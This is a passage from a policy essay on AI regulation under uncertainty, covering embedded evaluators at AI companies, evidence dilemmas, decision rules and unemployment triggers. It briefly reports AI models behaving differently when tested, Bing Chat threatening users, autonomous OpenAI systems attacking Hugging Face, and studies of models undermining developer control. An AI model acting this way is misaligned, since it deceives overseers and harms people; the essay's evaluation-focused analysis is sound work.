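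| Differing definitions | Can test alternatives | Fixes one definition without showing it is best | Shows how much each definition matters | Best chance of agreeing on one, or on why two are needed |
| Differing prior beliefs | Little help | Makes people commit to a prediction | Can measure their influence | Can show what evidence would change them, if any would |

In the minimum wage dispute, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez have already rerun the other side's studies, so doing so again would probably add little. A many-analyst study could show how much each choice of method affects the results. Neumark and Dube could then agree in advance on which choices suit a particular question, such as whether a national minimum wage would raise low-paid workers' total pay.

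Research on AI and jobs needs a reanalysis sooner, because so much of the debate depends on private payroll records. After that, the Stanford and Danish teams would be good candidates for an adversarial collaboration, especially as the Danish data on employers that encouraged chatbots end in 2024. The two teams could choose a set of firms that adopted AI in 2026, agree on similar firms to compare them with, and write down how large a difference in hiring each team expects. They would need to say beforehand what they would conclude if that difference didn't appear.

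## Should AI regulators wait for better evidence, and who should produce it?

A joint study of firms that adopted AI in 2026 would take a year or more, and by the time it appeared those firms would probably be using newer systems. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

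AI companies faced this choice in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several of them tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting to find out whether the danger was real. More time might not have settled the question, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and one that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards.

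### Harms that leave little evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence isn't a fair sample of AI's harms. One reason is that companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler biases remain in the ideas the model associates with that group.

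The worst harms may leave no evidence until it is too late to prevent them. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each mission, it would have had a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so its clean record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

But we'd also expect nine successes from a safe shuttle, so a lack of evidence can't show which technologies need rules. Casper and colleagues concentrate on biases that hide harms, but benefits can be hard to measure too, such as an earlier diagnosis for a patient whose doctor used AI.

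Casper and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on showing that any particular harm is likely. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

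Their 15 goals include requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. Governments would get the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the European Union, China and the United States, fully required independent risk assessments.

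Such rules would also change what companies write down. Lawyers often advise companies against documenting dangers, because someone suing the company could use the documents in court. If every developer had to keep records and courts could compare them, a company with thin records would look careless. This would work only if the law also required specific tests, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to avoid testing.

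### What supporters of evidence-based policy want

People who call for evidence-based AI policy disagree on many other issues. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of older technology. For example, a chatbot that gives a novice dangerous instructions adds little risk if the novice could find the same instructions with a search engine.

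In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues reply that the article's milestones, such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm, are too vague to show when governments have enough evidence to act. They also complain that the article didn't disclose five authors' industry ties. Some of the five have since disclosed such ties in print.

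Many in this camp now want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it. They recommend testing before release, more disclosure to the public and governments, and databases of harmful incidents. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. These measures overlap heavily with Casper and colleagues' list. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes a burdensome measure, such as a ban on releasing a model.

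### How an early rule can do lasting damage

Casper and colleagues answer the objections that paperwork is a burden and may lead to stricter rules later. A stronger argument against early regulation is that a bad rule can create its own supporters and destroy the evidence against it.

Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost $1 million a year. A company with revenue of $1 billion spends 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million spends 20% and may have to close. If it closes, the large company has one less competitor and a reason to defend the law. The auditors also have a reason to defend it, because it brings them business. If no disaster follows, supporters can credit the audits, but nobody can observe the products the start-up would have made.

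Rules can outlast the evidence for them. In 1977 the United States began requiring a warning label on foods sweetened with saccharin because high doses had caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research found that the cancers came from a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. Even this inexpensive process rule stayed in force for 23 years.

Casper and colleagues could reply that their goals mostly concern developers of the most advanced systems, so a small start-up wouldn't need an audit. Whether it would depends on where the law sets the threshold. Many proposals base the threshold on the computing power or money used to develop a system, and Casper and colleagues concede that both can be poor measures of its risk.

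Delay can also entrench a product. After five years without rules, schools and employers may have built their work around it, and its maker may have much more to spend on lobbying. So the case against early rules is strongest for bans and expensive approvals, which can stop useful products from appearing, and weak for requirements to register a system or report an accident.

### How to recognise manufactured doubt

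Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay rules long after the evidence was strong. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the sources of three similar-sounding calls for caution about regulation: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI bill. The resemblance is striking, but it is very weak evidence of the members' motives, because people who honestly don't know the answer also ask for more research.

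The comparison has two other problems. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger proved real and left out cases like saccharin, where makers of diet products disputed the findings of harm and turned out to be right that they didn't apply to people. The evidence against tobacco in 1965 was also much stronger than today's evidence for most AI harms. The US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer, and independent studies in several countries supported that conclusion.

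An outsider can learn more from how the doubters behave than from what they say.

| What to check | Honest disagreement | Manufactured doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with no stake in the answer | They disagree with one another | They mostly agree, and industry-funded studies differ |
| Private and public statements | They match | The company is more worried in private |
| Access to data | Critics can get the data or a good reason why not | The doubters hold the data and keep it back |
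| What would change their minds | They can name a result | They ask for more after every new study |
| Plans to collect evidence | They support them or suggest better ones | They oppose them all |

Neither withheld data nor industry funding is enough to show that doubt about a study is in bad faith. A company may withhold data to protect its customers' privacy, and industry money doesn't always corrupt research, as shown by the Health Effects Institute, which got half its funding from vehicle and engine makers. One dispute can also contain doubt raised in both good and bad faith. In the New Jersey minimum-wage dispute, Neumark and Wascher shared their payroll data with the economists they were criticising, while the restaurant lobby's institute withheld its own.

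The dispute over AI and young workers looks honest by these standards. Academic teams reached different answers, and the Stanford economists published results that weakened their own case. But a lobbyist can still exaggerate a real disagreement, so these checks apply to people who use the research as well as those who do it.

Private statements are usually the hardest to check, but an outside evaluator recently saw some. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public version was overconfident, though this is far less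 serious than denying that smoking causes cancer. If the evaluator had read only the public version, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference.

### Panels of scientists

Governments have several ways to get evidence that both sides might accept. Scientists can review published research, evaluators can work inside AI companies, and researchers can analyse records that companies or governments hold.

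| Source of evidence | Who controls the conclusions | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, after outside review | Mainly published research | No policy recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Members serving in a personal capacity | Existing research | No policy recommendations |
| Reports led by the NeurIPS conference (proposed) | AI researchers | Published research | Not yet settled |
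| Evaluators inside AI companies | The evaluators | What the company lets them see | The company can redact |
| Payroll and AI usage records (proposed) | Any qualified researcher | Confidential records in a secure facility | Nothing that identifies a person or firm |

The International AI Safety Report is the most developed of the panels. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on drafts, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. They recommend no policies, which probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to keep taking part.

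A panel can explain why studies disagree, but it can't see data that the original researchers kept confidential. If only a few economists have access to a company's payroll records, a panel of a hundred experts can do little more than judge what those economists published. Panel reports also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report published its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, so a minister who wants to know about a system released in March may have to wait most of a year.

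In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a broader, 40-member panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, which covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, came out on July 1, 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The UN panel can speak for more countries, but both reports depend on research that others have to do.

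Another proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise consensus reports. Its researchers know the technology well and could respond faster than a body that answers to governments. But many of them work for the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. They also cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Few AI researchers are labour economists, so NeurIPS would be better placed to judge whether a model can evade its safeguards than whether it has reduced graduate hiring.

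### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test most AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why these tests miss some dangers. A model could do serious damage while a company is using it internally, which may begin long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the finished product can't show. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive people, says pre-release tests could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

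In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. This comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR has only the company's agreement.

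METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

An outside evaluator may be free to disagree with a company but not to publish the evidence for its view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is the kind that rival researchers should examine.

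Britain's Parliament couldn't get the evidence either. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4. White's *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. White refused to provide the redacted material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

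Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the evidence. It says the information could help other developers move faster, and publishing it would make things worse if rapid AI progress is the danger. But that reason doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a small public body that can keep secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on security. Casper and colleagues propose giving governments the full documents and the public redacted ones. That would fit this case, although it would need a law that Britain doesn't have.

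### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can read a few models' raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working out an answer. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. The staff will report which requests OpenAI refused.

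The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argued that some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is in internal use, so the public may learn least about the riskiest models. OpenAI's board should learn more, because its safety committee will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer investigation, in which a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so even when OpenAI redacts the evidence, readers can tell whether the evaluators found no problem or couldn't investigate properly.

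OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot doesn't provide it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

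That second point is fair, but the larger weakness in both companies' arrangements is that they are voluntary. An evaluator who wants access next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company this year, even if nobody mentions this. METR has criticized Anthropic, which suggests the pressure isn't overwhelming. A legal right of access would still be better, especially if someone other than the company chose the evaluators, as the Health Effects Institute's panel did for the air pollution studies.

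### Payroll and usage records

Evaluators inside AI companies can't find out whether AI is taking graduates' jobs, because most of the evidence is at the companies that might have hired those graduates. A national statistics agency could collect it by linking payroll records to a regular survey asking employers which AI tools their staff use and for what. Economists would then know which firms use AI, instead of guessing from exposure scores.

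AI companies could report monthly totals showing how much people use their products for each kind of work. Anthropic already publishes similar figures, but one company's data can mislead. If half of a country's translators switched from Claude to a rival chatbot, Anthropic's figures would show a drop in AI use for translation even if translators used AI as much as before. To avoid this, every large company would have to report using the same categories. The totals would still be incomplete, because chatbot companies often don't know their users' occupations and have to infer them from what they ask.

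Sharing these records raises fewer difficulties than sharing an AI laboratory's secrets, because publishing the number of 23-year-old accountants in firms that use AI wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful model. The main danger is to privacy, which statistics agencies already protect by having approved researchers work in secure facilities and checking results before release. The agency shouldn't be able to block a finding because a minister or an employer dislikes it. Researchers who expect opposite answers should get access on the same day.

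Collecting the data would cost money, and some employers would resent another survey. But a survey is much easier to stop than a ban, and it would be useful whichever side turned out to be right. The survey can't wait until researchers agree, because although payroll records from 2026 will probably still exist in 2030, managers who weren't surveyed in 2026 are unlikely to remember which of their staff used AI and what they used it for.

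## How can a government choose when the studies still disagree?

Ministers often have to decide before better records exist. Suppose a government is considering a £2 billion programme to help young people into work. Two credible studies disagree about whether AI is keeping young people out of work, and one of them must be right. If study A is right, AI is keeping them out, and the programme would prevent harm worth £6 billion. If study B is right, it isn't, and the programme would achieve nothing.

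| Gain compared with doing nothing | Study A is right | Study B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Run the programme | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The 6 is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much a first job matters compared with other uses of the money.

### Acting on the odds

The usual approach is to calculate the expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the answers. If p is the probability that study A is right, the programme's expected value is:

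p × 4 − (1 − p) × 2 = 6p − 2

Suppose that acting gains 4 if study A is right and loses 2 if study B is right. If p is the probability that study A is right, the expected value of acting is 6p − 2, which is above zero when p is more than one third. At a probability of 0.4, acting is worth 6 × 0.4 − 2, or 0.4. The government should therefore act even though it thinks study B is more likely to be right, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss.

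Many people would instead keep things as they are until a study clearly showed that a change would help, as medical researchers often do with new drugs. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that the usual statistical tests limit how often researchers make each kind of mistake but don't account for how much damage it does. A government that waited for a statistically significant result would be far more careful about wasting 2 than about missing a gain of 4.

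The main objection to expected value is that nobody knows p. Study A's economists might say 0.9, and study B's might say 0.1. Manski calls contradictory predictions based on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", and thinks a government may have no credible way to assign them probabilities.

That is a serious problem, but the government doesn't need an exact probability. If its advisers' estimates run from 0.4 to 0.8, they all support the programme, because they are all above one third. The calculation fails to settle the matter only when some estimates are above one third and others below. A government that refuses to name a probability and does nothing is still acting as if the probability were below one third.

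### Choosing without probabilities

Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result the government gets and the best it could have got if it had known which study was right. Under this rule, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the choice is all or nothing, the full programme has a worst regret of 2 and doing nothing has a worst regret of 4, so the government should run the programme. But suppose it can run a smaller version, and that costs and benefits shrink in proportion. If it runs a fraction f of the full programme:

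- regret if A is right = 4 × (1 − f), the gain it missed
- regret if B is right = 2 × f, the money it wasted

A bigger programme reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the worst regret is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 4 × (1 − f) = 2 × f gives f = 2/3. The regret is then 4/3 whichever study is right.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a general formula for choosing between an existing policy and a new one:

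share for the new policy = (its best case − value of the existing policy) ÷ (its best case − its worst case)

Here that is (4 − 0) ÷ (4 − (−2)), or two thirds again. He compares this to buying both shares and bonds because nobody knows which will do better.

People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Doing nothing could leave the country 6 worse off, while the full programme never costs more than 2, so maximin favours the full programme. Maximin would still favour it at a cost of 5.9, even though it would then save a net 0.1 if A were right and waste 5.9 if B were right. At that cost, minimax regret would recommend a programme one sixtieth of the full size.

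The main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each study is to be right. If every adviser gave study A a 5% chance of being right, the rule would still recommend two thirds of the programme, with an expected loss of about 1.1. The rule is also sensitive to extreme claims. If a lobbyist persuaded ministers that the programme might prevent harm worth 20, the recommended share would rise to 90%. This worry is plausible, since both parties in Congress have liked to quote the top of an official range.

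The rule's result can also change when someone adds an option that the government then rejects. For example, the earlier all-or-nothing choice could also include a subsidy for firms that adopt AI, worth 5 if AI is harmless to young workers and −10 if it isn't. The government can choose only one option.

| | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the programme | 0 | 7 | 7 |
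| Do nothing | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Subsidise AI adoption | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Doing nothing now ranks first, although the subsidy is the worst option in the table and the programme is no worse than before. Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such failures as a sign that the person choosing faces real ambiguity. But a minister would struggle to explain to Parliament why considering a subsidy, which was then rejected, had led the government to decide against the youth programme.

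A two-thirds programme also helps some young people but not others in the same position. Manski accepts that this conflicts with treating equals equally, but points out that a lottery gives everyone the same chance, and that governments already choose people at random for jury service and tax audits. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes exceptions where moral duties rule out a split or fixed costs are large. If a lottery added more than 2/3 to the cost of the youth programme, the full version would have the smaller worst regret.

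Some policies can't be split. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, which affect everyone's climate wherever they come from. Releasing a dangerous AI model is similar, because a ban in two thirds of the country protects nobody once anyone can download the model.

### What another study is worth

The value of information is how much better the government can expect its decision to be if it learns more first. Suppose that p is 0.4 and the government could find out today which study is right. With probability 0.4, it would learn that A is right, run the programme and gain 4. Otherwise it would do nothing and lose nothing. Its expected gain would be 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. The expected gain from acting now is 0.4, so perfect information is worth 1.2.

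People who distrust probabilities can use another version of this calculation. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) defines the value of learning as the reduction in the worst regret. Perfect information would cut the worst regret from 4/3 to zero, so it is worth 4/3.

The government usually has to wait for the answer. Suppose a year's wait would settle the question but destroy half of the programme's benefit. If study A is right, the programme would then prevent harm worth 3 at a cost of 2, for a gain of 1. With a 0.4 probability that A is right, the expected value of waiting is 0.4, the same as acting now. Waiting is therefore better only if delay destroys less than half of the benefit. This limit falls as the government becomes more confident in study A. At a probability of 0.8, the government should wait only if delay destroys less than about 8% of the benefit.

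This assumes that the new study will settle the question, but at least 89 studies didn't settle the minimum wage dispute. Suppose the new study has an 80% chance of pointing to the right answer. In 100 such decisions, study A would be right in 40. The new study would correctly point to A in 32 of those and wrongly point to A in 12 of the other 60. The government would run the programme 44 times, gaining 4 in 32 cases and losing 2 in 12. Over all 100 decisions, that averages a gain of 1.04 per decision. Without the new study the average is 0.4, so the study is worth 0.64 per decision.

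| Chance that the new study is right | Value of the study | Benefit that a year's delay can destroy before acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 33% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 6% |

A study with a 55% chance of being right would be worth nothing here, because even if it favoured B, the probability of A would fall only to about 0.35 and the government would still run the programme. Before paying for research or waiting for it, officials should ask which result would change their decision, because they have no reason to wait if they can't name one.

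### When delay or action can't be undone

A delay loses more of the benefit when the harm is irreversible. A graduate who finds a good job a year late and then catches up has lost little. But suppose many graduates never catch up, so that 4 of the 6 in harm is permanent after a year. A programme started then would prevent harm worth 2 at a cost of 2, so waiting would gain nothing even if it produced perfect evidence. The government should therefore act now and take the expected gain of 0.4.

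Research on how much a bad start to a career lowers pay ten years later could matter more to a government's decision than another study of whether AI causes those bad starts. For some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, delaying action could eliminate its whole benefit.

Action can be irreversible too. Suppose that once the programme begins, its staff and suppliers make it hard to close, so the loss if B is right is 5 instead of 2. The programme is then worth starting only if the probability of A is above 5/9, or about 56%. At 40%, its expected loss is 1.4. So a fear of lasting harm isn't enough to justify acting early unless the government can also stop the programme.

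### Starting small and being able to stop

Suppose the youth programme runs for two years. Each year costs 1 and, if study A is right, prevents harm worth 3. Evidence that settles whether study A is right will arrive after the first year, whatever the government does.

| Plan | Gain if A is right | Gain if B is right | Expected value at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both years | 4 | −2 | 0.4 |
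| Wait a year, then run the second year only if A is right | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Start now, and stop after a year if B is right | 4 | −1 | 1.0 |

The third plan is a programme with an expiry date. It is worth 0.6 more than committing to both years because the government can stop after the first. Starting now is also better than waiting, but only because the probability of A is above one third and the first year is worth running for its own sake.

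The case for starting is stronger if the government can get evidence only by running the programme. Starting now and stopping if it fails would be worth 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one fifth. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that institutions which favour the existing policy can stop a society from learning whether a new one is better. Britain's Low Pay Commission had this problem because its gradual increases in the minimum wage gave it little evidence about larger ones.

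A government can run a pilot to find out whether a programme works, which is more useful to know than which study is right. In the example, the programme works if study A is right and fails if study B is right. In practice, a hiring subsidy might help young people even if high interest rates caused their trouble, or fail even if AI did. The government can test the subsidy by offering it in a randomly chosen half of a group of towns, without settling what AI has done.

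Pilots can also mislead. If employers hire 100 subsidised graduates instead of 100 unsubsidised ones, the people in the programme will do well but total employment won't change. The evaluators need to count jobs among all young people in each town, including those who didn't take part.

A government can expand a policy in phases as evidence arrives. Manski illustrates this with an invented school programme. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. The new programme's average could be anywhere from 0 to 4, so his formula assigns it (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5% of pupils. After a year, 90% of the pupils in the new programme have completed their first year. Its average must now be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share of pupils assigned to it rises to 40%. As more results arrive, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100%, when the results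 show an average of 3.1. He notes that drug trials usually give a new treatment to a tiny share of patients, often volunteers, and measure short-term signs such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks.

An expiry date has drawbacks too. Employers may not build training around a subsidy that could disappear next year, and a useful programme can lapse because legislators are busy. An expiry date also does little good if nobody has measured the results before the renewal vote, so the original law should include an evaluation with its own budget. Private money might help. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes a commitment of $200 million to a fund for research trials and programme evaluations, though a government should want evaluators who don't depend on an AI company for their next grant.

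### Insurance that pays only if harm occurs

The youth programme costs 2 whichever study is right, while insurance costs much less if the harm never happens. Suppose a scheme costs 0.2 to run and pays out another 1.8 only if study A is right. If the payments prevent as much harm as the programme would, the scheme is worth having when the probability that A is right is above about 5%. Cash may be a poor substitute for a job, but even if the payments prevented only half as much harm, the threshold would be about 17%, still well below one third.

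Governments can also offer insurance that doesn't depend on why someone lost a job. Yank-Jacobs points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (2026) that economists often need to wait for more data to find out why employment has changed. A benefit that required proof that AI caused a job loss would make people wait too. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead recommends better support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly treats uncertainty about AI as no excuse for failing to help workers now.

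In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) describes three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of office workers within about a decade, the "patient" expect change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. He recommends better data, and pilots of short training courses and wage insurance, as policies that are "robust across all scenarios".

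Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If it covered half the difference, someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would receive $10,000 a year until the payments ended. Few people will claim if the patient camp is right, but if the alarmed camp is right, the government will already have a tested scheme to expand.

The evidence for wage insurance is mixed. Tawil cites research finding that it raised the long-term earnings of American workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) reads the American evidence as showing that the scheme paid for itself, because people claimed less in unemployment benefits and paid more income tax. But Anthropic describes studies from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. Tawil suggests a pilot, which makes sense for a policy with this record.

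Wage insurance is less robust than Tawil suggests because it pays only people who find another job, and many wouldn't in the worst future the alarmed camp describes. It also requires a previous wage to compare with the new one, which a graduate who has never been hired doesn't have. The scheme could help a 45-year-old customer service agent replaced by AI, but it would do little for the young people at the centre of the current dispute.

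### Letting an indicator decide

A trigger policy takes effect, tightens or lapses when a named indicator crosses a set level. Both sides can support one while disagreeing about AI. People who believe study B expect the indicator not to cross that level, so they expect the policy to cost almost nothing. The policy also lets those who believe study A get help for young workers without first having to convince the other side.

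Anthropic's June framework uses the US unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" because people understand the rate, the government measures it regularly, and it reflects the health of the labour market.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments for people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
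| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income |

The unemployment rate was 4.3% at the time, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic presents the proposals in the first row as worth adopting now, so only those in the other two rows depend on unemployment rising. It also wants better statistics and a government unit to track AI's effects in each sector.

Preparing these responses in advance is a good idea, but "about 10%" and "above historical peaks" are too vague to trigger a policy automatically. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and how many people are in the labour force, but sets no level at which any of these should lead to action. The company also has a stake in where the thresholds are set, because at 10% it would support rules on how fast firms displace workers, and above that it might face new taxes, though it says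 it is willing to pay its fair share.

Anthropic's own research revealed a bigger problem three months later. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), its economists modelled three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the "substantial" one, AI can do half of all knowledge work and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, yet unemployment reaches only 4.6% (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Unemployment would pass the 10% mark only in the extreme one, where it reaches nearly 12%.

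Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* shows unemployment rising among knowledge workers and falling in other occupations, which is partly why the national rate stays low. The figures aren't forecasts. The model leaves out recessions and doesn't follow individual workers, and some economists who reviewed it questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. But if Anthropic considers the substantial path realistic, it should want a trigger that would detect it.

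Job losses among young workers are even easier to miss in the national unemployment rate. If people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of the workforce and their unemployment rate doubles from 7% to 14%, the national rate rises by 0.08 × 7, or about 0.6 points. That would take it from 4.2% to 4.8%, still below even the 5% level. Anthropic offers young people entering work an investment account before unemployment reaches that level, but admits that the accounts won't cushion job losses in the near term. Its monthly payments for people who can't find a first job start only when unemployment reaches about 10%.

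Congress is considering higher triggers too. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the trigger for the full 52 weeks is 8.5% unemployment. Only the extreme path of Anthropic's three would reach it. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards, which would help some people before any trigger is reached.

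The 52-week extension may suit a deep recession, when jobs are scarce for everyone, but even then it is hard to time. The United States has extended benefits in states with high unemployment since 1970, but Anthropic notes that the triggers for these extensions can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

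### Choosing the indicator

The disputes over AI and jobs show how other possible triggers would perform.

| Indicator | Who measures it | When it moves | Can it detect harm to young workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National unemployment | Government survey | After many people have lost work | Barely |
| Unemployment among recent graduates | Government survey | Within months, but with a lot of noise | Yes, unless they take worse jobs or stop looking |
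| Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations | A payroll company and academics | Within months | Yes, but researchers dispute the cause and revise the method |
| Benefit claims by occupation | State agencies | After layoffs | No, if nobody hired them in the first place |
| Tests of what AI can do | Researchers and AI companies | Before jobs are affected | No, because they measure AI and not workers |

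Graduate unemployment rises every summer, so a policy triggered by a simple threshold could switch on each June and off again in the autumn. Comparing each summer with earlier ones solves that problem but brings back the argument over which years are normal. Legislators should choose the comparison years before they know the next figures, as researchers do when they prespecify a study.

The payroll measure behind the Stanford team's 19% gap is more sensitive. But a law that relied on it would depend on one company's clients and on exposure scores, and a routine revision by the researchers could start or stop a subsidy. Official figures can cause this problem too, as in Britain, where a change to the pay survey raised the minimum wage.

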